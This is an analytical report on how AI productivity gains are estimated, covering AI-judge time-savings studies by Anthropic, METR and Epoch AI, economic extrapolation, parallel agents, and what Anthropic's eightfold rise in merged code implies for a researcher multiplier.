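Surveys ask people to imagine how long their work would have taken without AI, and people often get this wrong. Some researchers now put the question to a language model, called an AI judge. The judge reads a record of finished work, such as a chat log or a code change, and estimates how many hours a skilled person would have needed to do it by hand. Dividing that estimate by the time the person actually spent gives the time savings factor:

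time savings factor = estimated time without AI / time spent with AI

If an engineer spends 2 hours directing an agent and the judge estimates that the same work would take 10 hours without AI, the factor is 5. The method is easy to apply because nobody has to give up AI and the records accumulate as people work. But the time without AI is a guess, and in some studies so is the time the engineer spent.

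### Three uses of a judge

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (Tamkin and McCrory, November 2025) used Claude to estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations from the company's chat service would take with and without AI. By Claude's estimates, the average task would have taken 1.4 hours by hand, and AI cut the time by about 80%, a factor of 5. The estimated saving was about 95% for compiling information from reports but only 20% for checking diagnostic images.

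Claude could not see what people did after a conversation ended. If a task would take 90 minutes by hand and the conversation lasts 18 minutes, the estimated speedup is a factor of 5. If the user then spends another 18 minutes checking and correcting the answer, the true factor is 2.5.

Amy Deng of METR used something closer to a measurement of time with AI, instead of an estimate. Deng collected 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions that seven METR staff ran in January 2026. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, shortened each transcript by summarising what the agent did, but kept the code changes. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the parts that succeeded. Failed and abandoned work counted as zero, and so did work that exists only because of the agent, such as writing its instruction files. The person's time on all of this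 still counted as time with AI, so a day of failed attempts lowers the factor.

To measure that time, Deng divided each day into 10-minute windows and counted those in which the person typed at least one message. Each window counted once, even if the person typed in several sessions. The result is only approximate. Someone who types at 10:05, reads the agent's code for half an hour and replies at 10:35 is recorded as working for 20 minutes, and someone who types a single word is recorded as working for 10.

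The table shows the results. The fourth column is the product of the second and third, and gives the approximate amount of unaided work that the judge saw in each person's average day.

| Staff member | Hours with Claude Code per active day | Time savings factor | Implied hours by hand per day | Average number of main agents running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.3 | 11.6 | 132 | 2.32 |
| B | 4.1 | 6.3 | 26 | 1.52 |
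| C | 3.9 | 5.1 | 20 | 1.40 |
| D | 2.0 | 3.9 | 8 | 1.17 |
| E | 3.0 | 3.3 | 10 | 1.19 |
| F | 3.2 | 3.2 | 10 | 1.26 |
| G | 1.3 | 2.1 | 3 | 1.05 |

With the uncertainty included, the factors run from about 1.5 to 13. Taken literally, they mean that A did about 20 months of full-time work in 26 days. The mean and median factors across A's sessions were close, so a few extreme sessions do not explain this result. Some sessions were extreme, though. In one, A sent two messages asking an agent to evaluate 23 software tools. The judge estimated that this would take 785 minutes by hand, which gave a factor of 196.

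Epoch AI analysed 7,524 pull requests that engineers merged into the public Codex repository between April 2025 and June 2026, focusing on 41 core contributors. Three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, read each pull request's description and a sample of its code, and estimated how many hours one engineer would have needed without AI. Epoch took the middle estimate and added up each contributor's hours for each day. It did not measure the time engineers actually spent. An engineer working by hand cannot do more than 24 hours of work in a day, so a higher total suggests that AI did part of the work.

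The share of contributors' active days that reached 24 hours rose from 2.0% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8.2% a year later. The 2.0% is based on only two of 101 days. The third quarter of 2025 is a more reliable baseline because it had 422 active days, and its share was 0.7%. From that quarter to the second quarter of 2026, the share rose about twelvefold, with nearly all of the rise in 2026.

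The work counted for one day can also exceed 24 hours without any help from AI. Epoch spread the hours for each pull request over the days on which its author saved changes, so someone who worked on a change for four days and saved it once would appear to have done everything in one day. Epoch acknowledges that it could not check this step. However, these long days without AI would appear about equally often in every quarter unless engineers changed how often they saved their work.

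### How accurate the judges are

Researchers have mostly tested whether AI judges rank tasks correctly by how long they take, but a judge can do that and still get every duration wrong. If it doubled every true time, its estimates would correlate perfectly with the true times, but every speedup factor calculated from them would be twice the true value.

In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) used a small OpenAI model to estimate the size of the tasks people gave to Codex. The share of individual users who sent at least one request estimated at eight hours or more of human work rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. This measures what people asked for, whether or not the agent succeeded. The share can also rise because people send more requests. If one request in a hundred is that long, someone who sends 10 requests has about a 10% chance of sending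 at least one long request, and someone who sends 30 has about a 26% chance.

The next table lists how each group checked its judge. A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement.

| Study | Compared with | Correlation | Error in the length of the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Recorded times for 1,000 software tasks | 0.46 | Short tasks too long, long tasks too short |
| METR | Staff estimates for 34 transcripts | 0.83 | Usually within 2 to 3 times, mostly too long |
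| Johnston and colleagues | Five fastest human solvers of 1,000 programming puzzles | 0.65 | Generally too long |
| Epoch AI | The other judges | 0.95 to 0.98 | Highest of three estimates typically 2.5 times the lowest |

METR's judge looks the best of those compared with people, but it had the easiest test. Nobody knows how long the 34 pieces of work would have taken by hand, so Deng compared the judge's estimates with staff members' guesses, mostly about their own sessions. Anthropic's judge had to predict the times developers had recorded, and was given only the title and description of each task. The developers' own estimates, made with full knowledge of the project, had a correlation of 0.67 with the recorded times.

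Epoch's judges agreed closely about which pull requests were large, but much less about their exact size. Epoch also reran 20 pull requests with longer reasoning, which changed the typical estimate by about 10%, and then gave the judges the full code and tools for reading files, which barely changed the estimates. These tests show that the estimates are stable, but not that they are accurate. Epoch says METR's check does not carry over to Epoch's study, because Epoch's judges saw finished code and METR's saw whole sessions.

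The 24-hour threshold is sensitive to errors in the size of the estimates. If the judges' figures are double the true values, a day estimated at 24 hours of work contains only 12, which a determined engineer could do by hand. The rise over time is more reliable, because a constant error affects every quarter equally. But the error may not be constant. If the judges mistake the greater length of AI-written code for extra work, the totals will grow even when engineers accomplish no more. Epoch told the judges to assess difficulty and treat length as a weak signal, which should reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

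Deng proposes checking the method against a randomised trial. METR already has some suitable data, because its first trial recorded how long 110 tasks took without AI. An AI judge could read only the finished code for those tasks, as Epoch's did, and its estimates could be compared with the recorded times.

### Why the figures are upper bounds

Even if an AI judge estimated time savings perfectly, the result would overstate the productivity multiplier. The time savings factor is a new-task speedup, usually the highest of the three multipliers, and it covers only the part of the job that people gave to AI. METR and Epoch therefore present their results as upper bounds, though Deng calls METR's a soft one.

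Some of the work would not exist without AI. One METR employee said this of 3.5 of the 8 pull requests they labelled for Deng, which made up about 47% of the estimated hours. Anthropic's staff said it of 27% of their Claude-assisted work. If 47% of the estimated hours behind a factor of 4 were for such work, and that work were worthless, the factor would fall to 2.1. The extra work is probably worth something, so the right figure would lie between 2.1 and 4.

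People also give AI the tasks they expect it to do well, and may gain nothing on the rest. The engineer in the earlier example codes for half the day, so a speedup of 4 on the code gives an overall speedup of only 2.5.

The judge also overstates the speedup because it estimates the time for an experienced engineer, whereas METR's staff tend to do work they specialise in. If a job would take the engineer 10 hours and the specialist 6 without AI, and takes 2 hours with it, the judge's estimate gives a speedup of 5 times, but the specialist's actual speedup is 3 times.

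The judge's estimates were also too long in most of Deng's 34 checks, partly because of limits in the records. A user who gives up and closes a session without complaint looks satisfied, so the judge tends to count the work as a success. It also reads each transcript separately, so it may count the same job twice if someone abandons a session and starts again in a new one. Epoch had a similar problem with code that engineers had removed and later put back, and it excluded the cases it could identify from their titles.

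At the end of a working day or the next morning, Deng also asked several colleagues how many times faster Claude Code had made that day's tasks. Every answer was below the judge's figure for that person. METR's staff also gave unusually low estimates in its survey, which makes this weaker evidence.

Some errors make the estimates too low, so the bound is soft. The transcripts leave out gains from chatbots and other coding tools, and Epoch's judges saw only code that engineers merged. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) asked staff at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, to evaluate the coding agents they used. In 89% of evaluations by technical staff, the respondent had used the agent that week for something other than writing code, such as analysis or planning.

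### From single tasks to the whole economy

Tamkin and McCrory used Hulten's theorem, a standard result in economics, to turn their 80% estimate into a figure for the United States. Under this theorem, when one activity becomes slightly more efficient, total output rises by the size of the improvement times the activity's share of the economy. For example, if work that makes up 11% of the economy becomes 1% more efficient, output rises by about 0.11%.

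A fivefold speedup is far from slight, but it can be broken into about 162 successive improvements of 1%, since 1.01 multiplied by itself 162 times is about 5. If the work keeps its 11% share throughout, each step adds 0.11%, and together they add almost 18%. The natural logarithm does the same sum in one step, which is how METR gets its figure of a little over 17%:

0.11 × ln 5 = 0.11 × 1.609 = 0.177

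Spread over ten years, this is the 1.8% a year that Anthropic reports. (The 0.177 is a logarithm, so the exact rise in output is 5^0.11, or 1.19 times.) In the full calculation, Claude estimated how each occupation divides its time among the tasks in a US government list. The researchers gave each task its own speedup, or none if it did not appear in the conversations, and then weighted the occupations by their share of all wages.

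METR objects that the requests people bring to Claude may not represent a whole entry on the task list. Suppose translating documents takes a translator 10 hours a week, with 2 spent on simple paragraphs and 8 on contracts that need careful work by hand. The translator uses AI only for the paragraphs, which it makes five times as fast to translate. Every request to Claude then shows a fivefold speedup, but the 10 hours fall only to 8.4, a speedup of 1.19. If every entry on the list were like this one, the gain for the economy would be 0.11 × ln 1.19, or about 2%, instead of the 17.7% calculated from a fivefold speedup. Time spent on the entry would not reveal the problem either, because the translator might fill the freed hours with more paragraphs.

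Two months later, Anthropic revised the estimate in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026). It reduced each task's gain according to how often Claude seemed to succeed at the task, and also let the elasticity of substitution, σ, differ from 1. It calculated each figure both for chats and for requests that customers' software sent directly to Claude.

| Assumption | Added productivity growth, percentage points a year |
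|---|---|
| Tasks always succeed, σ = 1 | 1.8 |
| Gains reduced for failures, σ = 1 | 1.2 (chats), 1.0 (software) |
| Tasks always succeed, σ = 0.5 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Gains reduced for failures, σ = 0.5 | 0.8 (chats), 0.6 (software) |
| Tasks always succeed, σ = 1.5 | 2.2 to 2.6 |

An even larger source of uncertainty, described in a footnote, is how often a task had to appear in the million conversations before the researchers counted its speedup. Counting every task that appeared at least 15 times would have raised the result to about 5 points a year. They required 200 appearances because that cut-off reproduced the earlier 1.8, so the new figure does not independently confirm the old one.

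All of these numbers are based on the assumption that the whole economy takes up the AI of late 2025 over ten years and the models never improve. They are averages over all workers, most of whom do little of the work Claude was helping with. The same formula gives a larger multiplier for one programmer. Claude estimated that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code. If AI made only that work five times as fast, the programmer's multiplier would be 5^0.23, or about 1.45.

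### Several agents at once

An engineer with agents can start a second task while the first is running. For example, a task that takes 2 hours by hand might take 30 minutes of the engineer's attention and 90 minutes of the agent working alone. If the engineer waits for the agent, the task still takes 2 hours, so the multiplier is 1. Directing three more agents during the wait raises the multiplier to 4, because the engineer then completes four tasks every 2 hours.

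Deng suspects that METR's first trial may understate what AI can do because it assigned tasks one at a time. Developers in METR's second trial had trouble reporting their hours. Deng's 10-minute windows partly avoid this problem, because a window still counts as 10 minutes when someone directs four agents during it.

Deng measured concurrency as the number of agents working for a person at once, averaged over the time when at least one was running. Staff member A, who had by far the highest factor, averaged 2.32 main agents, and nobody else averaged more than 1.52. Among the others, higher factors mostly went with higher concurrency, although D, E and F, in the middle of the table, run in the opposite order. When Deng also counted the helpers that main agents launch to do parts of a job, A's average was 2.74.

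A had organised his whole working day around this. His detailed plans and instructions for checking the results let some agents run alone for one to three hours, and he often had more than ten sessions open. He also sometimes used an automatic loop to give an agent the same instructions repeatedly, which may have inflated his count of running agents when the loop was doing nothing useful.

Seven people are too few to tell whether running more agents caused the higher factors. A may have had work that divides easily, or may have filled the extra sessions with tasks of little value. A count of finished tasks also leaves out the effort of directing several agents. The 14 developers interviewed for *ParallelPilot* (2026), all regular users of parallel agents, described the burden of coordinating them and keeping track of what each was doing. Having an agent do the coordinating doesn't always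 help. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) compared coding agents that could split a job among helpers with agents that could not, across 2,124 runs. Splitting used more tokens, and whether it improved the results depended on the tool and the task.

Most people were not yet running several agents at once by mid-2026. Johnston and colleagues counted how many Codex agents each user ran at the same time during one week of June. About two thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran more than one at a time. Among OpenAI staff, only 10.7% never ran more than one, and 28.6% ran five or more at once at some point in the week. A trial that assigns one task at a time may therefore give a nearly correct estimate for an ordinary developer but a badly wrong one for an engineer at an AI company.

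Deng recommends that future trials let people work on several issues at once, or give them jobs large enough to divide among agents. Trials could also fix the task and count only the hours in which the person is active. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this kind, in which participants had eight active hours to speed up a model-training script. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8. This is the gain from the newer model over the older one, so measuring the full multiplier would still require some participants to do the task without AI.

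## What AI companies' own output figures imply

AI companies have complete records of what their own engineers produce, and in 2026 they began publishing some of the totals. These totals measure code and agent activity rather than the value of the work, and converting them into a multiplier requires a model with several debatable assumptions.

### Eight times as much code

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines merged per engineer had stayed level from 2021 to 2024. They began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. Kwa reports that output was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026.

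Anthropic also gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025 in one passage. Output had already risen in 2025, so an eightfold rise relative to that baseline would be more than eightfold relative to 2024. Kwa uses 2021 to 2024, which is equivalent to using 2024 alone because output was flat over those years.

The word "typical" is also misleading, because the figure is an average. Anthropic divides the code it merges by the number of people who contributed any code in the previous twelve months. Suppose nine out of ten engineers merge 4.4 times as much code as before and the tenth merges 40 times as much. The average increase is about 8 times, but none of the ten engineers is close to that.

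Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code came out in February 2025. Anthropic counts the lines merged into production that it can trace to Claude. It considers the figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines and because the lines not credited to Claude include code that other software generated automatically. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but their estimate includes scripts and experimental code.

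Combining the two figures supports Anthropic's view that 80% is too low. If engineers merge eight times as much code as in 2024 and 20% of it is not Claude's, that 20% is 1.6 times what an engineer merged then. Engineers are unlikely to type more code by hand now than they did before agents existed, and one told Anthropic they had written none for about five months. Much of the 20% is therefore probably Claude's or automatically generated.

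The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to the multiplier. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a post from about October 2025, argues that engineers would probably be less than twice as productive if AI wrote 90% of the code, since AI makes it easy to generate code of very low value. If an engineer still writes 100 useful lines a day and AI adds 900 lines of throwaway scripts, AI has written 90% of the code, but the engineer's useful output has hardly changed. The post also disputes a statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI was already writing 90% of the company's code, and estimates that the share of merged code was then closer to 50%.

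### Is the new code as good as the old?

Anthropic considers whether the code works and whether another engineer can understand it and build on it. To assess whether it works, Anthropic had Claude judge whether Claude Code sessions succeeded without the user having to correct the agent. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The rate may be too high because a judge that reads only the session cannot know about defects that appear weeks later, but this error would not easily produce so large a rise.

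The evidence on code quality is staff opinion. Many at Anthropic think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not all staff agree. An automated reviewer now checks every proposed change at Anthropic. The company tested the reviewer on its older code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai website. This is good evidence that the reviewer is useful, but it does not show whether new code contains fewer bugs than old code.

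InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes how the team that builds Claude Code works now that Claude writes about 90% of its code. One pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and the team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of the code. This looks like the cognitive debt that Storey warns about, and a count of merged lines won't measure the harm it does.

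Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain. It also says it does not reward staff for lines of code, so they have less reason to inflate the count than engineers at the company that ordered a doubling of pull requests.

### From lines of code to a researcher multiplier

Kwa published a calculation in July 2026 of what the eightfold rise implies for the researcher multiplier. Claude checked the mathematics, but no second person did. The simplest version assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI does not speed up the rest of their work, and that a new line of code is as good as an old one. Under Cobb-Douglas, the multiplier is then

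8^0.5 = 2.83.

The assumption that researchers spend half their time coding is a guess, roughly the median of what people told Kwa they found reasonable, and the multiplier depends heavily on it. It would be 2 if they spent a third of their time coding and 4 if they spent two thirds. At 23%, Claude's estimate for programmers in general, it would be 1.6.

The result depends much less on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between code and other work. Cobb-Douglas sets σ to 1, and Kwa repeated the calculation with the CES function for other values. This is harder than it was for the engineer in the earlier examples, because there the speedup per hour of coding, g, was known. Anthropic reports only the total rise in code, M, which also depends on how many hours people now spend coding:

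M = g × (hours of coding now / hours of coding before).

If people divide their time as well as possible, the total rise in code and the multiplier, U, are related by

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1).

This and the CES formula for the multiplier together determine g and U for each σ. The table shows their values for M = 8. The fourth column follows from the third because time not spent on coding goes to other work.

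| Elasticity σ | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Other work, compared with before | Researcher multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 1.93 times | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 1.66 times | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | unchanged | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 0.34 times | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 0.1 times | 3.07 |

The multiplier barely changes because two effects nearly cancel out. When code and other work are complements, eight times as much code is worth little by itself, but the researcher has also moved hours out of coding and does more other work. At σ = 0.5, the researcher does 1.66 times as much other work, and the CES function gives 1 / (0.5/8 + 0.5/1.66) = 2.75. When the two are good substitutes, the extra code is worth much more, but the researcher has given up most of the other work to write it.

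This near-cancellation is a coincidence of the number 8. For values of σ close to 1, Kwa shows that the logarithm of the multiplier changes by about

β(1 − β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ − 1),

where β is the share of time that went to coding before AI. The bracket is zero when ln M = 2, which means M = e², or about 7.4. At M = 8 it is only 0.08, so raising σ by 1 raises the multiplier by about 2%. If code output rose 40-fold instead, the multiplier would be 3.6 at σ = 0.5 and 11 at σ = 2, and the method would give no useful answer without a good estimate of σ.

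### Code that matters and code that doesn't

AI probably speeds up writing low-stakes code, such as a script for a quick plot, more than writing high-stakes code, such as the program that trains a large model. Low-stakes lines also tend to be worth less, so counting all lines equally overstates the gain. In the next version, Kwa therefore separates the two kinds of code and treats them as complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Kwa also assumes that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. If AI made writing low-stakes code 8 times as fast, it would make writing high-stakes code only twice as fast.

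Suppose researchers used to divide their coding time equally between low-stakes and high-stakes code. For them to produce eight times as many lines, AI must make low-stakes coding about 23 times as fast and high-stakes coding 2.8 times as fast. Researchers then spend about three quarters of their coding time on high-stakes code, because it has become the bottleneck. They produce about 12 times as much low-stakes code and 4 times as much high-stakes code. The number of lines rises eightfold, but the value of the code rises only about 6.2-fold. The multiplier is the square root of 6.2, or 2.49.

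| Share of old coding time on low-stakes code | Speedup, low-stakes | Speedup, high-stakes | Researcher multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.4 | 2.1 | 2.33 |
| 70% | 13.8 | 2.4 | 2.39 |
| 50% | 22.6 | 2.8 | 2.49 |
| 30% | 44.9 | 3.6 | 2.66 |

Kwa rules out shares below 30% because they would need even larger speedups, and shares above 90% because researchers at an AI company spend a lot of time on code review and large experiments. That leaves a range of 2.33 to 2.66. This estimate is less robust than the simple version because, with a 30% share, changing the elasticity between the two kinds of code from 0.5 to 2 moves the multiplier by up to 17% in either direction.

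### What could bring the multiplier below 2

AI may write more lines of code than a person would for the same job. METR's first trial offers some evidence, since ten of its developers completed tasks both with and without AI. Kwa estimates that their finished pull requests added 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI, with an interval from 1.22 to 2.57, and calls the central estimate "sketchy". Dividing the eightfold rise in code by 1.83 leaves a rise of about 4.4-fold, for which the model with two kinds of code gives a multiplier between 1.84 and 2.08. Under the simpler square-root rule, the ends of Kwa's interval give multipliers of 2.56 and 1.76.

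Those developers used tools from early 2025, and newer models may write longer or shorter code. Kwa doubts that verbosity inflates the eightfold figure by much more than a factor of two, because AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when output was 2.5 times the old level. For verbosity to explain the later rise to 8 times, models would have had to become much more verbose, and anecdotally they have not. But Kwa also notes that code may get more verbose as researchers work faster, because they no longer have time to read and trim it.

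Some of the new code may also come from Cadillac tasks, by which Kwa means code that is 5% to 20% as valuable as ordinary code and that AI writes more than 20 times as fast. If half of the eightfold output were worth a tenth as much per line as the rest, the total would be equivalent to 4.4 times the old output, and the square-root rule would give 2.1. The CES function already allows for some of this, because it gives each extra line less value than the one before. A further discount makes sense only if there is more low-value code than the function predicts.

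Not all code that nobody would have written by hand is of this kind. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one type of error in Anthropic's service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have spent that long on it, but customers probably noticed the drop in errors.

The model also assumes that researchers divide their time in whatever way is best for research, which fails if they code more because it is fun. Suppose AI makes coding five times as fast, and a researcher who used to code for half the day now codes for 80% of it because they enjoy it. The researcher writes 8 times as much code and does 0.4 times as much other work, so under the square-root rule the multiplier is √(8 × 0.4) = 1.79. Using the eightfold rise alone would give 2.83. Kwa expects this problem to get worse as AI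 gets faster, whereas verbosity is closer to a constant factor.

Kwa considers two other explanations unlikely. The first is that AI sped up a small part of the old coding work enormously and the rest not at all. Hardly anyone at these companies writes code by hand any more, which suggests at least some gain everywhere. The second is that the number of contributors changed. The average would fall if salespeople started to write a little code and rise if occasional contributors stopped.

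AI could also push the multiplier above 2.83 by speeding up work other than coding. If it made that work 1.3 times as fast, the multiplier would be 3.2. Anthropic has tested Claude on one part of this work, choosing the next step in an investigation. It asked models to suggest a better next step at 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone off course. A judge, a separate copy of Claude with access to the session's outcome, preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, where the researcher's choice had been good, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Researchers don't know in advance which kind of moment they are in, so the gain from such advice is probably much smaller than the 64% suggests.

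Kwa estimates that coding agents at Anthropic give a multiplier of around 2.5, and thinks it is probably above 2. Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush, who worked on METR's trials, agrees that a multiplier of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa relies too much on a single measure. Rush suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as long as human code and that about half of it might have very little value. Engineers would then be producing only about 2.5 times as much useful code, and the square-root rule would give a multiplier of 1.6. Rush also worries more than Kwa about who counts as a contributor. They disagree mainly about how much to discount the eightfold figure, and Anthropic could help settle this by measuring what its merged code does.

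### Two different elasticities

Kwa's calculation also gives a lower bound for σ. If the tasks were strict complements (σ = 0), as in the engineer's day, faster coding could at most double the amount of code, so an eightfold rise rules this out. At σ = 0.3, an eightfold rise would require researchers to code 114 times as fast and spend 3.5% of their time coding, or less than an hour and a half a week. Kwa assumes that the speedup is below 23 times and that researchers still spend more than 17% of their time coding, and concludes that σ is at least 0.5.

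Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.25 from GitHub data. With that value, an eightfold rise in code at Anthropic would mean that staff coded about 270 times as fast and spent 1.5% of the working week, or 36 minutes, doing it. This estimate need not contradict Kwa's, because the two describe different pairs of inputs. Kwa's σ concerns one person's code and that person's other work, such as planning experiments and writing up results. The GitHub estimate concerns the output of one stage of software production and the human effort at the next, such as finished code and the work of reviewing it. More code cannot make up for a missing review, but a researcher who can write experiments quickly can often test an idea instead of spending a day thinking about whether it will work.

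Demirer and colleagues also hold human effort at each stage fixed, while Kwa lets researchers move hours from one kind of work to another. Both estimates are uncertain. If Kwa's correction for verbosity is right and code output has risen only 4.4-fold, the same assumptions about speed and coding time put the floor at about 0.4 instead of 0.5.

### Why the laboratory speeds up less than its researchers

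In April 2026 Anthropic stated that AI had left it "well short" of a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress. The same document described the gain as concentrated in carrying out engineering work rather than in research judgement. This can be true even if each researcher is 2.8 times as productive, because progress also depends on computing power. With Greenblatt's exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing power, and computing power held fixed,

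2.83^0.55 = 1.77.

Code output in the first quarter of 2026 was 5.8 times the old level, which gives a researcher multiplier of 2.4 and a pace of about 1.6.

Still, 1.77 is not obviously "well short" of 2, and the exponent for labour is uncertain. Others expect that doubling the pace would take a much larger gain in labour. The next table converts each view into an exponent, assuming that the pace equals the multiplier raised to a fixed power, and applies that exponent to 2.83.

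| View | Researcher multiplier needed to double the pace | Implied exponent | Pace at 2.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's exponents, used by Kwa | 3.5 | 0.55 | 1.77 |
| Guess in Redwood Research's post on the staff poll | about 5 | 0.43 | 1.56 |
| AI Futures Project's model, as the same post understands it | about 8 | 0.33 | 1.41 |
| Anthropic, April 2026, if the 4x staff poll is the starting point | about 40 | 0.19 | 1.22 |

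Redwood Research disputes the last row, and that row may not reflect what Anthropic meant. But Anthropic's statement is compatible with Kwa's estimate in all four rows, so its claim about the pace is weak evidence against a researcher multiplier of 2.5 or even 3.

Kwa does not find the gap reassuring, because Anthropic's threshold counts only the acceleration that AI causes, and computing power is also growing roughly threefold a year. Under the same exponents, each year's growth in computing power multiplies the pace of research by 3^0.45, or about 1.6. If computing power grew eightfold over two years while the researcher multiplier reached 3.5, research would be proceeding about 5.1 times as fast as today's baseline without AI by the time the threshold was reached.

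### What the companies have published since

In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measures that laboratories could publish regularly. One of them, the share of AI research and development done by AI, bears on productivity. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), by the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how the company built this measure. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated the work was on an Epoch AI scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

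By August, Claude "led" 26% of the work and was at least a collaborator in more than 90%, but did none of it with full autonomy. In March it led 1%, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story published by KSL.

These shares do not convert directly into a multiplier. If the 26% were a share of researchers' old working time, and supervising Claude on it took no time, Amdahl's law would give a multiplier of 1 / (1 − 0.26), or 1.35, before counting AI's contribution to the other 74%. But Anthropic drew the tasks from July, and researchers may have done many of them only because AI had made them quick. As with Epoch AI's judges, the rise over time is more reliable than the level.

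In October, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reported that the company was producing more code per person, closing more sales per salesperson and processing more contracts. Individual employees' output also rose as they took up new AI tools. Hiring more productive people can't explain that rise, because it was measured in the same people over time, but the report warns that adoption is not random.

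Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), an article about the report, quotes the report's figure that engineers were making commits at five times the rate of six months earlier. By the square-root rule, a fivefold rise in code would make each engineer 2.2 times as productive as six months before, when they already had strong agents. That seems high. Agents can save their work in many small commits, and Anthropic warns that more code does not necessarily mean better code or more benefit to the business. If lines of code had also risen fivefold from their second-quarter level, the total would be 40 times the old level, far outside the range where Kwa's method gives a stable answer.

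Wilmers and colleagues also found that by August Claude agents had worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. They added up the running time of sessions that employees directed, excluding waits of more than 30 minutes, and compared the total with a 40-hour week for each employee. Shorter waits apparently still count, and Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the agents spend more time waiting for people than working. Six agent hours therefore represent much less than six hours of work, and the ratio does not measure how much AI multiplies an employee's output.

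The same report offers some evidence about where the time goes instead. A member of the engineering and research staff would need 424 hours to read everything their agents write in a week, about two and a half times the 168 hours in a week. Staff in the infrastructure group spend 29% of their time on what the report calls "meta-work", such as sorting agents' requests and having one agent check another's output. One engineer complained that agents ask for help with trivial and serious problems in the same urgent tone. Meetings have grown by 16% among technical staff who do not manage others, and Wilmers and colleagues suggest that people now spend more time on strategy. Kwa's model predicts this shift of time from coding to other work if the two are complements, with σ below 1.

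OpenAI also distinguishes its researchers' activity from its overall pace. *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reports that the company's researchers contribute code faster and run more experiments, and that agents succeed more often at increasingly complex tasks. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise by less than these measures, because research has many possible bottlenecks. The company announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

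Experiment counts are closer to research value than lines of code are, but each experiment uses computing power, so if researchers run three times as many on the same chips, the average experiment must be a third of the size. Token counts, which measure how much the models wrote, are further from research value than either. The median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, according to Johnston and colleagues.

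Outsiders could check Kwa's estimate if a company published how much code its researchers produce and how they divide their time. The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the lines of code researchers change, how they allocate their time, the number of experiments, and the cost of agents relative to human labour.

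## Token counts and the value of lasting tools

By mid-August 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI computing a day, up from $14 in late March, according to Tunguz (2026), an investor who relayed the company's figures. If output had risen as fast, a researcher would have produced as much in one August day as in two months at the March rate. That is hard to believe, yet earlier in the year several large companies had ranked their staff by token use, as if people who used more tokens got more done.

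They did so partly because tokens are easy to count. AI companies bill by the token, so an employer can see how much each person uses without studying their work. Conaway (2026) argues in *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* that when an industry struggles to measure the value of something new, it measures whatever is easiest to count. Managers also wanted to get reluctant staff to try the tools, since about 30% of developers told DORA, where Conaway works, that they trusted AI output little or not at all. Ng (2026) points out in *What Comes After Tokenmaxxing?* that AI companies earn more when customers use more tokens, and that some of these companies published advice on running more agents in parallel.

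An employee at Meta built a leaderboard that tracked the AI usage of more than 85,000 staff and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". Gergely Orosz, in *The Pulse*, relays a report that these staff used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million each. That would have cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, though Meta probably pays much less. Engineers at Meta said that the people at the top of the leaderboard did throwaway work. A Microsoft engineer admitted to having AI build prototype features that the engineer then discarded, for fear of seeming reluctant to use AI.

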